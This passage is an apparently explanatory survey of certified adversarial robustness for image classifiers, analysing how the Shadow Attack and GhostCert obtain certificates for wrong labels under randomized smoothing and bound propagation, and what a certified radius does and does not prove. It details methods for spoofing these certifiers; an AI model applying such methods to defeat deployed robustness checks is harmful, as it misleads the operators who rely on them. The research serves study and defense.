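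Gaussian noise does not hide smooth patterns any better or worse than fine ones. If an attacker adds 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, the average value rises by 0.05. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves that average by only 0.5/√3,072, or 0.009, so the brightening is still easy to detect. A program that looks for checkerboards can detect one of the same strength just as easily, because Gaussian noise is equally strong in every pattern. Any advantage of smooth changes must therefore come from the patterns that the base classifier has learned to use.

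Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy images because it has to label noisy copies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of training in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Clean images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so the noise overwhelms fine detail first. Yin and colleagues hypothesized that a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and rely more on coarse patterns, which would make it more vulnerable to changes in those patterns.

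Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network, a network trained with noise and an adversarially trained one. They perturbed 1,000 test images with single wave patterns, each with an L2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate at each frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust than it at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest. In a second test, they added random noise with a norm of 8, filtered to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

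The pattern also appeared with more familiar image damage. Training on noise raised accuracy from 68% to 92% on images with shot noise, a grainy high-frequency disturbance. It lowered accuracy from 90% to 72% on images with artificial fog and from 82% to 57% on images with altered contrast, both mainly low-frequency changes. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato with similar findings at the same time.

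Yin and colleagues also examined the perturbations that projected gradient descent finds without any smoothness requirement. Against the adversarially trained network, these perturbations shifted towards low frequencies. So for at least one kind of hardened network, an attack optimized only to cause errors already tends to produce the smoother changes that the Shadow Attack's penalty favors.

These were ordinary networks that classified each image once, and the CIFAR-10 training noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.1, lower than any σ in the Shadow Attack experiments. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, did the same kind of analysis on smoothed classifiers. They tested three training methods: plain noise, the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues, and MACER, which trains directly for larger radii. When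 they added wave patterns with a norm of 4 to CIFAR-10 images, the average certified radius was below 0.3 for low- and middle-frequency waves with all three methods, but it remained high for high-frequency waves. Fog, frost, snow, and changes in brightness and contrast reduced the average radius by up to 54%.

Sun and colleagues provide the closest available evidence that smoothed classifiers are weak against smooth changes, but they did not measure spoofed certificates. They gave each wave a random sign instead of searching for the most harmful one, and they counted the radius as zero whenever the label was wrong. A low average radius could therefore mean either that the classifier gave wrong labels with large radii, or that the votes split and the right labels kept only small radii. To separate these cases, a researcher could run the Shadow Attack at low and at high frequencies with the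 same L2 norm and compare the spoofed radii.

Frequency also doesn't explain some of the measurements. Brightness changes are perhaps the closest of the standard tests to a gray shadow, yet they lowered the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network only from about 95% to 92%. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on fog itself, falling from 74% to 46% on the densest fog. The researchers suspect that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse patterns, because coarse patterns carry more of the content of a natural image.

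## Does the same attack work on bound-propagation defenses?

The Shadow Attack can also obtain certificates for wrong labels from networks certified by bound propagation. Ghiasi and colleagues tested it on 34 CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP. In their table, between a third and a half of the attacked images received a certified wrong label on average, depending on the group of networks. Bound propagation uses no random sampling, so sampling error cannot explain these certificates.

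### Reversing the training loss

CROWN-IBP training adjusts a network's weights until the computed bounds put the true class of each training image ahead of every other class. The attacker uses the same loss but adjusts the image instead of the weights, until the bounds put a wrong class ahead.

For a chosen wrong class ȳ, let m_j be the computed lower limit on the margin of ȳ over class j, for all images within ε of x + δ. Zhang and colleagues apply cross-entropy to these limits, which gives

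L(δ) = ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)),

where the sum runs over the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. The attacker minimizes this loss plus the penalties that keep the change looking natural.

The procedure certifies ȳ if all nine limits are positive. A limit of zero or less adds at least 1 to the sum and makes the loss at least ln 2 (about 0.69), so a loss below ln 2 guarantees a certificate. A loss of ln 10 (about 2.30) or more rules one out, because nine positive limits add less than 9 to the sum. The attacker can run the certifier's calculation and know the result before submitting the image. With smoothing, the attacker could only make a certificate likely, because the certifier draws fresh noise.

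The search requires computing how each pixel affects the limits. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe interval bound propagation as an enlarged neural network. Its inputs are two copies of the image, one with every pixel value lowered by ε and the other with every value raised by ε, and its outputs are the limits on the margins. Gradient descent works on this network as it does on an ordinary one. With interval bounds, each step takes about as much computation as running the original network twice, whereas the attack on smoothing ran that network 400 times per step.

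Ghiasi and colleagues also tried attacking the label alone, using ordinary cross-entropy on the network's scores. By their measure of error, this attack failed roughly 50% more often. An attacked image gets the wrong label if the margin for that label is positive, but it gets a certificate only if the margin stays positive after subtracting the bounds' allowance for nearby images. Suppose one attacked image has a margin of 0.5 and an allowance of 0.6, and another has a margin of 0.4 and an allowance of 0.3. Only the second gets a certificate, but an attack on the label would favor the first because its margin is larger. The training loss accounts for the allowance, so an attack that uses it would favor the second.

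The allowance varies between images because of the ReLU functions. A neuron whose input ranges from −0.6 to −0.2 outputs exactly zero and adds no uncertainty to later layers, while one whose input ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 passes on the full width of that range. An attacker who follows the gradient of the bounds can therefore benefit from switching off neurons that widen the bounds, as well as from raising the wrong class's score.

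Ghiasi and colleagues used far smaller penalty weights against these defenses than against smoothing, with 0.000009 instead of 0.3 for total variation. The penalty still favours smooth changes because it squares the total variation, which can be large. The single-pixel checkerboard with changes of 0.05, whose total variation was 595, would incur a penalty of about 3.2, more than the search could gain by lowering the loss from 2.30 to zero. However, the paper's example pictures come from the smoothing experiments, so they do not show how natural the attacked images look in the bound-propagation experiments.

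### Robust error and attack error

A bound-propagation certificate either holds or fails at the chosen ε, so Ghiasi and colleagues count certificates instead of averaging radii. They use two error rates:

- Robust error is the share of natural images that the network either mislabels or labels correctly without a certificate.
- Attack error is the share of attacked images that the network either labels correctly or mislabels without a certificate.

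Robust error is the percentage of natural images that do not receive a certified correct label, so lower is better for the defender. The attacker wants a low attack error, which is the percentage of attacked images that do not receive a certified wrong label.

Ghiasi and colleagues tested the attack on nine small and eight large network designs, each trained once for ε = 2/255 and once for ε = 8/255. The table gives the median they report for each group, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. The last two columns show the differences.

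| ε | Networks | Robust error, % | Attack error, % | Natural images with certified right label | Attacked images with certified wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 57.55 (52.46–60.67) | 53.89 (45.90–65.74) | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 53.90 (52.52–56.05) | 49.77 (46.21–51.79) | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 72.15 (71.28–73.66) | 66.94 (63.43–71.02) | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 71.17 (70.79–72.29) | 67.32 (64.04–71.16) | 29% | 33% |

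In all four groups, attacked images received certificates for wrong labels more often than natural images received certificates for right ones. If half of the images sent to a typical small network at 8/255 were attacked, at least 54% of its certificates (33 of every 61) would be for wrong labels. The share would be higher if the network also certified some of its own mistakes on natural images.

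The pattern did not hold for every network. At 2/255, the highest attack error was 65.74%, on a small network, which is higher than the robust error of any small network at that setting. For the large networks at 2/255 and the small ones at 8/255, the highest attack error was below the lowest robust error, so the attack had the lower error on every network in those two groups.

Ghiasi and colleagues label the middle figures as means, but the robust errors are the medians that Zhang and colleagues published. The table therefore compares medians for natural images with means for attacked ones. The attack errors would still be lower if both were means. For the small networks at 2/255, the lowest, median and highest values imply a mean robust error of at least 55.6%, above the mean attack error of 53.89%. The same calculation gives the same order for the other three groups.

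The label-only attack cannot have produced 50% more errors in every row, because at 8/255 on the small networks that would raise the error rate from 66.94% to just over 100%. If 50% is a rough average, attacking the label alone probably obtained almost no certificates at 8/255 and perhaps 20 to 25% at 2/255.

### The conflict over the smaller radius

Ghiasi and colleagues write that at ε = 2/255 their attacked images "certify roughly 15% of the time", and add in brackets that the attack error is below 85%. Their table gives mean attack errors of 53.89% and 49.77% for that radius, so 46% and 50% of the attacked images received certificates. Those errors are below 85%, but the certification rates are roughly three times the 15% given in the text. Even the most resistant network certified 34% of the attacked images.

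The preprint contains both figures. Ghiasi and colleagues' ICLR 2020 abstract gives no success rate, so it can't be used to tell which is right.

The table is more believable. Its figures for 8/255 match the statement in the text that attacked images certify more often than natural ones at that radius. If the rate at 2/255 were 15%, the attack would have obtained certificates half as often at that radius as at one four times as large, whereas natural images certify more often at 2/255. The networks differ between the two radii, so this argument is not conclusive. The 15% may be left over from an earlier version of the attack. Ghiasi and colleagues released their code, and the networks are public, so another group could rerun the experiment to check.

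### Certified mistakes without an attack

Neither error rate gives a separate count of natural images that a network mislabels and certifies without any attack. Robust error includes them, but it also includes mislabelled images that get no certificate. Without a separate count of the certified ones as a baseline, readers cannot tell from the table how many of the certified wrong labels the attack caused.

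Nobody has reported how many of the natural images that these networks mislabel receive certificates. The number could be large, because the networks make many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that the median small network at 8/255 mislabels 59.18% of natural images. Its robust error is 72.15%, so out of every 100 natural images, it labels 28 correctly with a certificate, labels 13 correctly without one, and mislabels 59.

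Ghiasi and colleagues do not state whether they attacked all the test images or only those that the network labelled correctly. If they attacked all of them, some of the 33% with certified wrong labels may have had those labels before the attack, so the attacker would not have needed to change those images. In principle, natural mistakes could account for the whole 33%.

If only correctly labelled images were attacked, the attack caused all of the certified wrong labels, but the comparison with natural images is unfair. The network labels about 41 in 100 natural images correctly and certifies 28 of those 41 (68%). Attacked versions of the same images would receive certificates about half as often as the originals, so the claim that attacked images receive them more often would be wrong.

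The large networks at 2/255 give firmer evidence. The attack obtained certified wrong labels for at least 48.2% of images on each. Zhang and colleagues give the ordinary error rate for three of these eight networks, and the highest is 43.57%. Even if those three networks certified all their natural mistakes, at least 4.6% of the images must have gone from a right label to a certified wrong one, assuming that both groups used the same test images. The true share is probably much higher. A researcher could measure it by recording the label and certificate of every image before and after the attack.

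### What a deterministic proof changes

These spoofed certificates hold with certainty, whereas smoothing certificates have a small error rate. A deterministic proof is still as open to spoofing as a statistical one, because neither uses the true label.

A more precise verification method would not help either. A complete method, which certifies every robust label, would certify every attacked image that interval bounds certify on the same network. It might also certify some for which the interval bounds were too loose.

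The success rates do not show that bound propagation resists the attack better than smoothing. The rates of 98.5% and 100% against smoothing excluded images on which the classifier abstained, and they required no minimum radius. Against bound propagation, an attack counted as a success only if the wrong label was certified at a fixed ε, and the networks certify fewer than half of natural images correctly.

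Spoofing matters when a system certifies images as they arrive. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) calls this online certification and contrasts it with offline certification, in which developers measure robustness on a test set and can discount certified mistakes. According to the paper, a system that obtains a certificate "can be sure that the input was not manipulated", but the Shadow Attack had contradicted this claim a year earlier.

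The attack in that paper instead aims to make certification fail, so that the system must abstain and use a fallback, such as a human reviewer. It targets a class of methods that includes CROWN-IBP. A Shadow Attack that produces a wrong label without a certificate would have the same effect, although it counts as a failure when measuring attack error.

### Later tests

There appears to be no published test of the Shadow Attack on a newer deterministic certifier. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, which develops a successor to the attack, covers only randomized smoothing.

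Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the closest later experiment in *Et Tu Certifications*. They compared their attack with projected gradient descent on a small network certified by interval bounds, using the MNIST handwritten digits. They tested only on MNIST because of the computation required, and did not fully tune either attack. They looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, and required only that the certificate at the attacked image be larger than zero.

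That requirement excludes many attacked images under smoothing, where a narrow majority leads to abstention, but almost none under interval bounds. As ε shrinks, the bounds converge to the network's actual scores, so any image whose top class is strictly ahead has a certificate at some tiny ε. The experiment is evidence that an attacker can use certificates to guide a search against this kind of defense, but not that the resulting certificates are large.

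*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys Lipschitz-bounded networks, a newer deterministic family. These networks limit how fast their outputs can change as the input changes. If moving an image by a distance d can change a margin by at most K × d, a margin of M gives a certified radius of M/K. When K is the same for every image, an attacker needs only a large margin for a wrong label to get a large certificate for it. The reasoning behind the Shadow Attack therefore applies to these networks too, but how large a margin a natural-looking change can produce remains untested.

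One certifier for such networks had a different flaw, which let it issue false certificates. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler and colleagues (2025) found that an error in code by Leino and colleagues made it certify any output in which all the scores were equal. Such a tie is the least robust result possible, because the slightest change can break it. With access to the weights, an attacker could use gradient descent to find an input with all scores at zero, and the code would certify it at any ε. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a program against its specification. Correct code prevents these false certificates, but it still issues a valid certificate for a wrong label whenever the margin is large enough.

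## Why does a certificate say nothing about distance from legitimate data?

A certificate covers a region around the submitted image. The calculation uses no information about where legitimate data lie, so it cannot measure how far the image is from them. An unaltered photograph and a heavily altered one can therefore receive the same label with the same certified radius.

### What the certifier receives

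The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues takes as input the base classifier, the noise level σ, the image, two sample sizes and the error rate α. Bound propagation takes the network's weights, the image and ε. Neither method takes the true label, an earlier version of the image or a record of its origin. Two files with identical pixel values therefore get the same certificate, apart from sampling variation, even if one is a photograph and an attacker built the other.

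Legitimate data affect the certificate indirectly, because the training images shape the network's weights. Training only determines which label the network gives each region of the input space, and a region with a single label can extend far beyond any training image.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines a certifier as a function that takes an image and returns 1 or 0. The certifier is sound if it returns 1 only when the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε of the image, whether or not that label is correct.

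Mangal and colleagues also note that "certified defense" can mean a way of training a network, a way of scoring it on test images, or a check on each new input at run time. True labels are not available at run time, so the check cannot use a definition of certified radius that includes them, such as the one in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022).

### A classifier that certifies everything

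A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels every image "cat" never changes its label, so a certificate for any input is true at any radius. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image would always report a radius of 1.91, the largest that this number of copies allows. Bound propagation would find a margin that does not depend on the input and would certify the label at every ε.

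One in ten CIFAR-10 test images shows a cat, so nine in ten of these certificates would be for wrong labels. The classifier would also certify television static as a cat. Its certified accuracy would be 10% at every radius up to the maximum, which would reveal the problem, but we can calculate that accuracy only because the test images have true labels.

No useful classifier can certify every input. If a classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog", the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and images next to that point have almost no certified radius. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that any non-trivial classifier with real-valued inputs fails to be robust somewhere, however small the perturbation size ε is. In one example with a single numerical input, the label switches at about 0.6946 and the critical training point is 0.7. Testing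 only the training points would show the classifier to be robust for every ε below 0.0054, although it has no robustness beside the switch.

If training pushed the label changes into the empty space between classes, legitimate images would get certificates and strange ones would not. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) requires a classifier to give any two inputs within ε of each other the same label, unless it abstains on at least one of them. The paper's ideal is a classifier that abstains only on inputs unlike the data, but the definition does not require this because it compares inputs only with each other. A classifier that always answers "cat" satisfies the definition, and so does one that always abstains.

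### What a certified radius does imply

A certificate does support one conditional inference about the label. Let x be a clean image and x′ = x + δ the submitted image, which still shows the same object. Let R be the certified radius at x′. Suppose that the classifier labels x correctly and that the perturbation δ is no larger than R. Then:

1. The clean image x lies within R of x′, because distance is the same in both directions.
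2. The certificate covers x, so f(x) = f(x′).
3. Since f(x) is the correct label for the object, f(x′) is correct too.

The user can read R from the certificate but cannot check whether the classifier labels x correctly or whether δ is small enough. Both checks require the clean image, and a user who had that image and its true label would not need the classifier.

Developers can replace the checks with assumptions. A threat model, the stated set of changes an attacker can make, limits δ. Tests on clean images give the chance that the classifier labels x correctly, though the usual scores leave this chance uncertain for images with large radii. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave 49% of test images a correct label with a radius of at least 0.5. It mislabelled or abstained on another 33%. If it had certified wrong labels at that radius for all 33%, only 60% of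 its certificates at 0.5 would have been for correct labels. The true share is probably much higher, but it can't be calculated from certified accuracy.

Conversely, if x′ still shows the same object as the clean image but has a certified wrong label, either the perturbation was larger than R or the classifier had already mislabelled the clean image.

Suppose an attacker adds 0.05 to all 3,072 values of a clean CIFAR-10 picture of a dog that the classifier labels correctly. This moves the picture an L2 distance of 2.77. If the classifier labels the brightened picture "cat" with a certified radius of 0.65, the average for attacked images at σ = 0.5, then every picture within 0.65 of it also gets the label "cat". The clean picture is more than four times as far away, so its correct label does not conflict with the certificate. If the attacker had added only 0.01 to each value, the picture would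 have moved 0.55. A certified radius of 0.65 would then have included the clean picture, so the certified label would have had to be "dog".

The user sees only "cat, 0.65", which is compatible with all of the following cases.

| Submitted image | Distance from its clean image | Is "cat" correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered cat | 0 | Yes |
| Unaltered dog that the classifier mislabels | 0 | No |
| Cat brightened by 0.05 | 2.77 | Yes |
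| Dog brightened by 0.05 | 2.77 | No |

A larger certified radius does not show that an image is closer to legitimate data either. In Ghiasi and colleagues' opening illustration, an unmodified ImageNet picture has a certified radius of 0.13, while the attacked version has a wrong label and a radius of 0.24.

Ghiasi and colleagues describe a certificate as "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated". This overstates what a certificate proves, even for small changes. If someone brightened the dog picture by 0.01, it could still be certified as a dog at 0.65. The certificate would prove only that no change of up to 0.65 had turned a correct label into a wrong one.

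### Is the radius the distance to the true class?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate of a given size at an input may belong to a correct or an incorrect class, so its existence does not show whether someone has attacked the input.

The theorem concerns what a certificate proves and does not establish whether attacked images tend to have smaller radii, which could make the radius a useful statistical clue. Cullen and colleagues think the radii of attacked images may be smaller because adversarial examples tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. In the Shadow Attack results, attacked images had larger average radii than clean ones on CIFAR-10 but mostly smaller ones on ImageNet.

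In the same paper, Cullen and colleagues also write that if the input is an adversarial example with a certificate, "then the certification is the distance to the true class". This does not follow from their description of a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest change of class.

One problem is that the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest label change, and it can be a loose one. For example, a constant classifier that always gives its class 75% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5, yet no change of any size would alter its label. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues searched for the smallest label-changing perturbations for real networks. The ones they found were typically about 56% larger than the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and more than twice as large on ImageNet. A better search might find smaller ones, so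 the true distance lies between the certified radius and the sizes they found.

The other problem is that the nearest change may lead to a third class. Suppose that the closest picture to the brightened dog with a label other than "cat" is 0.9 away, and that the classifier calls it a deer. The closest picture with the label "dog" might be 1.5 away, and the clean picture is still 2.77 away. The distances are then in this order:

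certified radius (0.65) < nearest label change (0.9) < nearest "dog" label (1.5) < clean picture (2.77).

The remark does hold for a linear classifier with two classes. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothing formula gives the exact distance to the boundary in this case, and with two classes, the only alternative to the wrong class is the true one. If the score is w·x + b, that distance is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w, so a score of 2 and a length of 5 give a distance of 0.4. Even then, the clean image could lie anywhere on the other side of the boundary, 0.5 or 50 away. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to a label change, but showing that an image is close to legitimate data would require an upper bound on its distance to a legitimate image.

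### When the object changes but the label does not

The inference above also depends on the altered picture still showing the same object. A large enough certified ball can include pictures of something else. The certificate guarantees that the classifier gives every picture in the ball the same label, so it must mislabel some of them.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this failure in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call the usual adversarial example sensitivity-based, because a small change to the image alters the classifier's label but not the content. In an invariance-based adversarial example, a small change alters the label people would give, but the classifier keeps its old one. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack moves the image outside the certified ball around the clean image, while an invariance-based attack can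 stay inside it.

Tramèr and colleagues used the MNIST handwritten digits, the only image data set on which networks could resist large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It used this image as a guide to alter the test digit, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. The team then asked 40 people to label the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose the same new digit.

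The program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%. The labellers were reliable on unaltered digits, agreeing unanimously on the labels of 98 out of 100.

The researchers then tested a network from Zhang and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched the human labellers' only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the handmade images, they matched 12% of the time. These figures are about what one would expect if the network kept the original label on nearly every image. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label for images that people now read as different digits.

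Networks without certificates showed the same trade-off. For images that were altered by up to 0.3 and that people had relabelled, an undefended network predicted the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never predicted it.

The danger depends on the certified radius. For each clean image, some smallest change makes people see a different class. A certified ball smaller than this change contains only pictures that still show the original class or that people can't label at all. A larger ball may contain a picture whose certified label is wrong. The MNIST limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 used to certify CIFAR-10 networks, so the experiment does not show that typical certificates for photographs have this problem.

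Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple. The change had an L2 norm of 19, about five times the largest radius that smoothing can certify with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies. But replacing a smaller object takes a smaller change, and Tramèr and colleagues also cite researchers who reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10 with changes of 25/255 per pixel.

A better measure of distance than the norm would be hard to find. Random noise with a norm of 19 is imperceptible in the goldfinch picture, whereas the pineapple changes what the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance under which images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images perfectly. With such a distance, a program could label any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

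### Radii for ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar images

Without an attacker, a small radius can be a useful warning that an image is mislabelled. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) estimated how far images lay from the nearest label change in an ordinary network. The median L-infinity distance was 0.000891 for correctly labelled images and 0.000167 for mislabelled ones, both well below a single brightness step. A randomly chosen correctly labelled image had a larger distance than a randomly chosen mislabelled one about 83% of the time.

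These were quick estimates from a one-step attack, not certified radii, and they depended heavily on the network. Adversarial training raised the median to 0.000491 for mislabelled images and 0.003338 for correct ones, without making the two groups easier to separate. A threshold chosen for one network would therefore not suit another. A user also cannot assume that the pattern will hold under attack, because the Shadow Attack searches specifically for wrong labels with large radii.

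Certified radii can also be large where a network's confidence in its prediction is low. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) compared the certified radii of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers at σ = 0.25 with the networks' scores for their predicted classes, and found that the two were barely correlated. Many ImageNet images had low scores but large radii, often at the maximum of about 0.95.

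This can happen because smoothing counts votes and ignores how confident each vote is. With 1,000 classes, a class can win a vote with a score of 5% if every other class scores less. If it wins on every noisy copy, even narrowly, it gets the maximum radius. Kumar and colleagues therefore designed certificates for the confidence score. They warn that these certificates depend on how well the score reflects the chance of being right.

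The images in that experiment came from the standard data sets, so they do not show what happens with unfamiliar inputs. There seem to be no published measurements of certified radii for pure noise or for images unlike the training data. An evenly gray image would be a simple test. Its noisy copies differ only in random speckle, which a network trained on noisy images has learned to ignore. The network might well give nearly all of them the same label, which would give the gray image a radius close to the maximum.

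*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) uses interval bounds to prove that a network's confidence stays below some limit throughout a region around an unfamiliar image. An ordinary robustness certificate sets no such limit. In one test, the network was trained on photographs of house numbers, and the unfamiliar images were random noise. With changes of up to 0.06 allowed per value, the network's confidence on a randomly chosen house number exceeded the proven limit for a randomly chosen noise image 94.7% of the time. But the proof applies only around the unfamiliar images the researchers chose to test, so it does not measure how far an arbitrary new image lies from legitimate data.

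## How far must an attacker move an image to get a false label certified?

If the clean image and the attacked image both have certificates, the attacker must move the image by at least the sum of the two certified radii. The attacked image's certificate alone does not show how far the image has moved. On a full-size photograph, a change of this minimum size can be too faint to notice. Published attacks have used changes several times larger than the minimum.

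### Why the radii add up

Suppose a classifier certifies a clean image x as a dog with radius r, and an attacked image x′ as a cat with radius R. Every image closer than r to x then gets the label "dog", and every image closer than R to x′ gets the label "cat". No image can have both labels, so the two certified balls cannot overlap.

Let D be the distance between x and x′, and let z be the image that lies a fraction r/(r + R) of the way from x to x′. Its distance from x is D × r/(r + R), and its distance from x′ is D × R/(r + R). If D were less than r + R, the first distance would be less than r and the second less than R, and z would have to be both a dog and a cat. Therefore

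‖x′ − x‖ ≥ r + R.

With smoothing, each radius has up to a 0.1% chance of being too large, so the bound has up to a 0.2% chance of failing. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the clean images in the Shadow Attack experiments had an average radius of 0.47 and the attacked ones 0.65. If an image had exactly these radii before and after the attack, the attacker would have to move it by at least 1.12, equivalent to a change of about 5 brightness steps in every pixel value.

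The argument works in any norm, including the L-infinity norm used in bound propagation. If a network certifies both the clean image and the attacked one at ε = 8/255, the attacker must have changed at least one value by more than 16 brightness steps. If the clean image has the right label but no certificate, the minimum drops to 8 steps.

The bound is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing does not change such a classifier's labels. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so more than half of the noisy copies fall on the same side of the boundary as the image. The certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary here, so an attacker who moves the image straight across the boundary travels r to reach it and R beyond it.

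For example, suppose a linear classifier has the score w·x + b, where w has length 5, and gives the clean image a score of −2. The image is then 2/5 = 0.40 from the boundary. To get a certified radius of 1.23 on the other side, the attacker must move the image at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63. Past the boundary, each unit of movement along w adds a unit of certified radius. A neural network has curved boundaries and more classes, so the radius may grow more slowly.

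The minimum also depends on which wrong class the attacker wants. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that gives a second way to derive their certificate. Let p be the share of noisy copies that vote for some class. When the image moves by a distance d, the quantity σ Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most d. If the wrong class has a share q of the votes at the clean image, then

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ R − σ Φ⁻¹(q).

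With σ = 0.5, a clean radius of 0.40 leaves at most 21% of the votes for all the other classes together. If one wrong class has that whole 21%, the attacker must again move the image at least 1.63 to get a spoofed radius of 1.23. The minimum rises to 2.39 for a class with 1% of the votes and 2.78 for a class with 0.1%. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can therefore aim for the runner-up, while one who needs a particular label may have to move the image much farther.

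### Attacks just beyond the certified radius

Changing an image's label takes a smaller perturbation than obtaining a large certificate for the new label. Cohen and colleagues tested how far beyond the certified radius an attack had to go to change a label, using images that a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled correctly and certified at some radius r. Projected gradient descent found a label-changing perturbation within 1.5r for 17% of the images and within 2r for 53%. The search may have missed such perturbations for the other images.

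Cohen and colleagues did not check whether the new labels had certificates, but the bound limits how large their certified radii could have been. An attacked image within 1.5r of the clean one can have a spoofed radius of at most 0.5r, and one within 2r can have at most r. To make the wrong label look more robust than the right one, the attacker must move the image more than twice the clean radius.

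In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues looked for the smallest change that gives a wrong label with any certificate at all. Their certification-aware attack uses the certificates themselves to guide the search, in two stages:

1. While the label is still right, the attack moves the image in the direction that most narrows the gap between the two leading classes. Each step is slightly longer than the certified radius at the current image, because a shorter step could not change the label.
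2. Once the label is wrong, the attack moves the image back towards the clean one. Each step is slightly shorter than the current certified radius, so the label is guaranteed to stay wrong.

The attack also tracks the balls it has already certified, which lets it take longer steps, and it caps the length of each step.

The second stage makes the change to the image smaller, but it also reduces the spoofed certified radius. Suppose a linear classifier gives the clean image a radius of 0.40, and the first stage ends at a distance of 1.00 with a spoofed radius of 0.60. Moving the image back toward the clean one by 95% of that radius, or 0.57, leaves it 0.43 away with a spoofed radius of 0.03.

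Cullen and colleagues require a certified radius above zero, because a radius of zero would probably prompt a closer look at the image. They calculate separate confidence bounds for the two leading classes, so a class can meet this requirement without a majority of the votes. At σ = 0.5, a class with at least 40% of the votes and a runner-up with at most 30% give a radius of about 0.07. The usual procedure would abstain here because it requires a majority.

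The table compares their attack with projected gradient descent on smoothed classifiers. The changes are median L2 norms over successful attacks.

| Images | σ | Certification-aware attack: success, median change | Projected gradient descent: success, median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91%, 0.83 | 92%, 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96%, 1.26 | 99%, 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63%, 1.14 | 82%, 2.05 |
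| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52%, 1.43 | 91%, 3.42 |

The medians exaggerate the certification-aware attack's advantage on ImageNet. The attack failed on more images there, and if those were the harder ones, leaving them out lowers its median. Image by image, at σ = 0.5, it still found the smallest change of any attack tested for 84% of the ImageNet images compared, and it took about 4.5 seconds per image, against 51 for projected gradient descent.

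An attacker can run this search without seeing a published certificate, because they can reconstruct it from the vote shares and σ. A rough guess at σ may be enough. In some tests, the attack still found smaller changes when it assumed a σ 50% too high.

The paper's measures don't include the certified radius at the attacked image. The results therefore show how little an attacker must change an image to get a wrong label certified at some radius, but not how much change a large radius requires.

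### How GhostCert works

Vo and colleagues designed GhostCert to get large spoofed radii from smaller changes than the Shadow Attack needs. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, they replace the Shadow Attack's penalties with a fixed limit on the L2 norm and allow changes only in selected parts of the image. Like Ghiasi and colleagues, they assume the attacker knows the network's weights and the noise level.

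GhostCert first chooses where to change the image. For convolutional networks, it uses GradCAM, a method that marks the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. For transformers, a newer type of network, it uses the network's own attention values. Both methods produce a saliency map S, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The map's blurry outlines ignore the edges of objects, so changes within them could leave visible traces. GhostCert therefore uses the Segment Anything Model to divide the image into regions that follow natural edges. It keeps the regions larger than 300 pixels and adds one more, made up of all the pixels that no region covers.

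Each region M then gets a score:

score(M) = (saliency inside M) / (number of pixels in M + saliency of the whole picture).

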